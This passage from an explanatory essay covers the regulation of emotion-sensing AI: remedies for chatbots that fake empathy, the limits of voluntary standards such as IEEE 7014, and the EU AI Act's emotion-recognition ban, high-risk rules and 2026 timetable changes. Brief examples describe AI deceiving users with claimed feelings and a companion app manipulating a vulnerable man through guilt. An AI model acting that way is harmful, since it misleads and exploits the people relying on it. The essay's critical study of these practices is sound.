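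As remedies, developers should explain weak empathy when someone first uses the product, repeat the explanation during long sessions, and mark replies that simulate support. They should also look for early signs of dependence and direct distressed users to human help. Gabbo's reply to the sad three-year-old would not have met these recommendations, because it claimed a feeling and did not direct the child to a person who could help.

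McStay supports the focus on general assistants with a 2025 survey he conducted with Vian Bakir. They screened 1,279 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 and found that 1,009 (79%) had used an AI companion. This figure depends on counting ordinary chatbots as companions, since 78% of the users named ChatGPT. About 5% used companions for romance or sex, and many more wanted advice. A rule that applied only to apps sold as girlfriends or boyfriends would not cover most of these teenagers.

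The survey gives weaker support for the remedies. Since 77% of the users already knew that AI can't feel, a message saying so would tell most of them nothing new. People can also know that a system has no feelings and still respond as if it did, as one of MeBo's participants admitted, so an explanation on the first day might not be enough. Repeated reminders are more promising, but someone confiding in a chatbot about a bereavement might find them cold. Bland compares the reminders to cookie notices, which people dismiss without reading.

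Two of the recommendations also conflict. To notice early signs of dependence, a company has to analyse what people confide, how often and at what time of night. This creates the same kind of sensitive record as Phang and colleagues' labels for ChatGPT conversations, and the privacy recommendations are meant to minimise such records. A company could reduce the risk by running the check on the user's own phone, showing the result only to the user and deleting it afterwards, but it would then have less evidence that its safeguards work.

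It is also hard to say how much pretence is too much. "I'm sorry to hear that" is ordinary politeness, but it implies a feeling the chatbot presumably doesn't have. The white paper *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024) is devoted to this question, and *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the recommended practice, raises it in its title. A sensible rule might allow phrases that users recognise as manners but not ones, such as "I missed you", that make them believe something false about the relationship. Developers could tell which phrases are which by asking users what they took each one to mean.

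### Do such rules change what companies do?

A company that ignores the standards faces no penalty. McStay, who chairs the group, accepts that a standard "counts for little until regulators give it teeth", for instance by writing it into codes of practice or making public buyers require it. Members of the group are briefing parliamentary groups and European regulators to encourage this. A hospital could also put pressure on suppliers now by refusing to buy a companion from any that don't follow IEEE 7014.1. In *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) argues for combining voluntary standards with regulation rather than using them as a substitute for binding law.

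One argument for voluntary rules is that they arrive before laws do, and Microsoft did act while, in its words, the laws were "lagging behind". But IEEE 7014 took five years, which Bland compares to a couple of generations in digital technology. Bland regarded the published text as a first version and wanted criticism to inform a second, though the working group is no longer holding official meetings.

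It is harder to know whether the rules have any effect. Microsoft credits its standard with the withdrawal, and the fit-for-purpose goal does lead to that decision. At the time, McStay listed other possible causes: bad publicity, critics inside and outside the company, and an early draft of the European Union's AI Act that focused closely on emotion. Microsoft gave no figure for what the feature earned. If it earned little, dropping it is weaker evidence of the rules' influence than giving up a popular product would be. The 2025 code of conduct is also hard to credit to voluntary action, because Microsoft says it designed the new version to fit emerging regulation.

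Companies also choose which examples to publish. Microsoft described a speech system it improved, a voice service it restricted and an emotion feature it retired. If a company carries out 500 impact assessments in a year, three good examples could equally come from a process that improved hundreds of products or from one that changed only those three. It would help if companies reported how many assessments they did, how many led to a change and how many stopped a product. Reviewers who have never stopped a product may not have seen one that needed stopping, or may lack the power to stop one.

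Direct tests of ethics documents are discouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing, made no observable difference to their answers. This is good evidence that showing people a code achieves little, but weaker evidence about Microsoft's standard, which requires teams to get approvals before they can build, or IEEE 7014, which requires people to write down their reasons. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) draw on interviews to reflect on the origins and early adoption of IEEE 7000, an earlier standard in the same series. Such interviews can show how a standard fits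 into a team's work, though people who have adopted one tend to be those who already believed in it.

A company could run a better test at little cost. It would randomly assign half of 40 teams planning emotion-sensitive products to follow the full process, including meetings with the people affected, while the others followed the company's usual procedure. Reviewers who didn't know which teams were which would then compare each team's first plan with the product it released, counting the features dropped, the uses ruled out and the changes made because somebody outside the company had asked for them. The last count would help to distinguish real consultation from a formality. For example, if a doctor's surgery invites two patients to a meeting after signing the contract for its phone software, they can't change anything except perhaps the wording of the leaflet.

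## The European Union's AI Act and emotion recognition

Microsoft's code of conduct and the IEEE standards bind only the companies that accept them. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and it also covers foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages. It places duties on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one professionally. A parent who switches on a talking toy at home is neither, and so has no duties under the Act.

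### Emotions inferred from the body

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

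The European Commission interprets emotion recognition broadly. It includes inferring emotions from faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats, brain signals and the way a person types, but not from the content of what they type. A company that analysed its employees' typing rhythm to find out who was unhappy would therefore be using emotion recognition, but one that ran their emails through a language model for the same purpose would not. EmoHeal, which picks a video based on what people write about their mood, falls outside the definition, while MathBuddy falls inside it because it uses a webcam.

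Recital 18, part of the Act's introductory text, sets two other limits on what counts as emotion recognition. The first excludes detecting an obvious expression, so reporting that a newsreader smiled isn't emotion recognition, but reporting that the newsreader was happy is. Microsoft's code makes the same distinction. The second excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The face software in the office study classified a yawn as surprise, which would count as emotion recognition under the Act, whereas classifying it as tiredness would not.

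Recital 44 gives the scientific case for strict rules. It says that emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and within one person, and it lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings. These correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues set for facial expressions. The objections seem to apply to text as well as bodily data, since software can also misjudge written words. An employer who learns from an email that someone is depressed knows as much as one who learned it from a camera. Data protection law still applies to the email, but the AI Act's special rules for emotion recognition do not.

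The meaning of "biometric" is open to dispute. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, uses the word only for data that can confirm who someone is, and a webcam program may detect a scowl without being able to identify the person. The Commission applies the AI Act's wider definition, but *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that under the Act's recital 14 the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court did so, many systems would fall outside the rules.

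### The ban in workplaces and education

Article 5(1)(f) bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers these places because workers and students are in a weak position to object.

The European Commission interprets both "workplace" and "education" broadly. A workplace can be an office, a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes online courses, vocational training and admissions tests, for students of any age.

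It interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve a medical device that carries the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. General stress monitoring doesn't qualify, nor does a system that looks for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to prevent theft. Even then, the employer must have an explicit need that no less intrusive method could meet, and may not use the data for anything else. Using emotion data to "build a case" against an employee, as the manager told researchers it could help to do, would break this last condition.

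Consent isn't an exception to the ban, so a call centre can't score its staff's voices for emotion even if they have signed a form. The European Commission's guidelines do allow employers to use emotion recognition for an employee's own training, which the Article itself doesn't mention, provided that the results never reach the human resources department and can't affect the person's job. Student actors and teachers may practise with it on similar terms. This seems sensible, but a court could overrule the guidelines.

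The wording of the ban leaves other gaps. The definition of emotion recognition covers intentions, while Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. An employer might therefore argue that it can legally use software to predict from faces in video calls who is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both emotions and intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unsettled. It also asks whether the ban covers a product with a different main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that can detect moods. The Commission's guidelines do rule out software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls. National governments can go further than the Act to protect workers, for instance by disallowing the medical exception at work.

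### Rules for other places

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but is classed as high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to manage their systems' risks, train and test them on suitable data, document how they work and monitor them after sale. The Act provides for independent bodies to assess these systems, though a provider that fully follows agreed EU standards can assess its own.

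The European Commission's draft guidelines classify smartwatches as high-risk if they detect feelings from data such as heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the draft calls for a narrow reading of the exemptions. A watch that tells only its owner that they seem tense could therefore fall into the same category as a police lie detector.

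Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers children and recordings that a deployer analyses later. People must be told by their first exposure, in a form that suits them and the place, such as a pop-up before a computer game. The Article doesn't require deployers to explain why they use the system, though data protection law may. Giving notice doesn't make an unlawful use lawful. Police can skip the notice where the law permits.

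How much this helps depends on whether people can leave. A player who sees the pop-up can close the game, but a patient who hears a similar message when calling the doctor will probably stay on the line.

Article 5(1)(b), by contrast, applies to any AI system, including a chatbot that reads only text. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort those people's behaviour, by design or in effect, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A companion app that made a man with dementia feel so guilty about ending conversations that he stopped eating properly would probably be banned. The slightly greater sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured when people left a warm chatbot would probably not count as significant harm.

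### Which rules applied in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed most of the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late. It did not change the dates for the emotion recognition ban or the duty to inform people.

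| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition and other Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

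In December 2026, a shop that reads its customers' faces has to put up a notice, but its supplier doesn't yet have to meet the Act's standards for data or testing. Some suppliers may never have to, because the high-risk rules will apply to a model that went on sale before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union confirms that companies can keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Deployers and providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption for older models gives companies a reason to release an emotion detector before December 2027 and then leave its design alone, which is a bad incentive because the technology badly needs improving.

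Enforcement of the bans is also recent. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's announcement that enforcement would begin on that date and be shared among the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this arrangement highly fragmented. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

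The Budapest Bank case shows how a regulator might reason, though it dates from 2022 and rests on the GDPR. The bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in voice recordings. Hungary's data protection authority found several breaches and, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It said the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position. It found the practice unacceptable even though it treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, under the GDPR. The AI Act would now ban analysing the employees' emotions but would class analysing the customers' as high-risk, so in this case the GDPR gave customers more protection than the new ban would have.

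### Four uses

| Use | Result | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre scores its employees' moods from their voices | Banned | Article 5(1)(f) |
| A school camera judges pupils' interest and attention | Banned | Article 5(1)(f) |
| A sensor warns a driver who is getting tired | Not emotion recognition | Article 3(39), recital 18 |
| A talking toy infers sadness from a child's words | Not emotion recognition, but other rules apply | Articles 3(39), 50(1) and 5(1)(b) |

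The European Commission allows a call centre to analyse customers' voices, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. The employee's voice is on the same call, so the software would have to separate the two and ignore the employee's. A supplier might claim that its software measures only loudness and speed, which are features of a voice and not emotions. That claim is sound if the screen shows decibels, but not if it displays an instruction to sound "perkier", as one customer service worker's did, because perkiness is a judgement about mood. The Commission says that relabelling an emotion as an "attitude" doesn't get round the ban.

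Under the Commission's guidelines, a school may track pupils' eyes during an online exam to see whether they are looking at notes, but not to see whether they are anxious. A student may choose to use a language app with emotion recognition, but a school may not require students to use the same app. An EU school therefore couldn't make its pupils use MathBuddy with the webcam on, even if a good trial showed that they learned more with it.

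Adding anger detection to a driver's fatigue sensor would make the system illegal for a lorry driver at work unless the safety exception applied. The employer could argue that furious driving can kill people, but it would have to show that detecting anger from a face is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. The evidence on reading emotions from faces makes that hard. In a private car, the anger detector would be high-risk but legal. The duty to inform people falls on deployers, and a private motorist isn't one, so it seems nobody would have to tell a passenger unless the carmaker itself was operating the system.

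The toy works from a transcript, so it doesn't infer emotion from biometric data. If it also listened for a trembling voice, it would become a high-risk emotion recognition system. It could even be illegal in a nursery that counts as an educational institution, although the ban would not affect a toy that ignored a child's crying and misheard the words. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design the toy so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a three-year-old.

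Brookings reported that the Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention toys, so a regulator would have to show that the toy exploited the child's age, distorted the child's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. Gabbo's cheerful answer to a sad three-year-old would almost certainly fail that test.

### Testing, impact assessments and consultation

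From December 2027, Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 will require providers to record what their data are supposed to measure, and to use data that suit the people and setting the system is meant for. This could help older people, whose faces and voices are scarce in the usual datasets. Article 15 will require the instructions to state how accurate the system is.

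These are mostly tests of the software. A provider could satisfy them with labels from onlookers, since the Act doesn't specify whose judgement should count as the ground truth. It also doesn't require a trial that compares people who used the system with people who didn't.

Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale, normally with the participants' informed consent. The Omnibus widened this to AI in regulated products but doesn't allow companies to test a banned use. A firm that believes its stress monitor helps office workers therefore can't run a commercial pilot to prove it. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a university might still be able to test such a monitor.

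The nearest thing to a check on people's lives is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which will also apply from December 2027. A deployer that has to do one must, before first use, describe:

- how, when and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain

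The deployer must also send the results of the assessment to the national authority. The duty to do an assessment falls mainly on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with a few others, such as lenders that score people's credit. A doctor's surgery that scans patients' calls for low mood would probably have to do one, but a supermarket that scans shoppers' faces would not.

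Article 27 doesn't require the surgery to talk to its patients. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. Article 35(9) of the GDPR is slightly stronger. It requires organisations carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", so an organisation that doesn't want to ask has to argue that asking would be inappropriate. The European Union now lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. This will save work, but the reused parts may come from an assessment that nobody affected ever saw.

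Workers have a firmer right to be consulted than patients, shoppers and children, for whom consultation is mostly only encouraged. The European Commission notes that EU employment law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives, following national procedures, when they introduce such technology. This duty still applies when an employer relies on the AI Act's safety exception. None of these groups has a right to veto the system or help design it. The Act mentions participatory design only in Article 95, among the aims of voluntary codes of conduct.

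The Omnibus requires the AI Office to draw up a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessment. It could include questions about whom the deployer consulted and what changed as a result. These questions would not create a duty to consult, but the regulator would see if a deployer left them blank.

### A wider ban or a narrower one

In a joint opinion on the draft Act, the EU's data protection authorities called for a much wider ban. They described AI that infers emotions as "highly undesirable" and said that lawmakers should prohibit it, except for certain health and research uses. Much of the Act's own reasoning supports this, since science too weak to judge an employee's face is also too weak to judge a shopper's. Yet the European Commission says the Act's ban doesn't stop a supermarket from using cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it doesn't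 track its employees and has safeguards.

The argument from power also applies outside work and school. Someone asking for asylum, claiming benefits or living in a care home may depend on the people running the system at least as much as an employee does. The Commission's guidelines put care robots outside the ban. A resident would have a right to be informed, and from December 2027 the robot's maker would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, but neither would let the resident turn the robot off.

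People who think the ban goes too far can point to tools that workers want, such as the private mood tracker that appealed to most participants in the office study. Some workers also hope for earlier detection of health problems, but the Commission rules out employers' systems that look for burnout or depression, even for workers who are willing to share this information and might get help sooner.

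The law seems right not to accept consent for systems that report to the employer, since few workers can refuse freely. An employer who wants to help can offer a confidential doctor's appointment without a camera. Private trackers are harder to rule out. An employee who wears their own watch and keeps the results is probably just a private user. An employer that provides the same watches risks breaking the law even if it never sees the data, because the Commission's exception for personal training may not cover general well-being.

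The disagreement is partly about whether the law should restrict emotion recognition according to where it is used or who receives the result. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(f) depends on place, but the evidence from workers suggests that the recipient matters more. A rule based on the recipient would allow the private tracker at work and forbid a care home from monitoring a resident who objects. It would also be much harder to enforce, because an inspector can see a camera in an office but has to trace the data to find out whether a manager ever looks at it.
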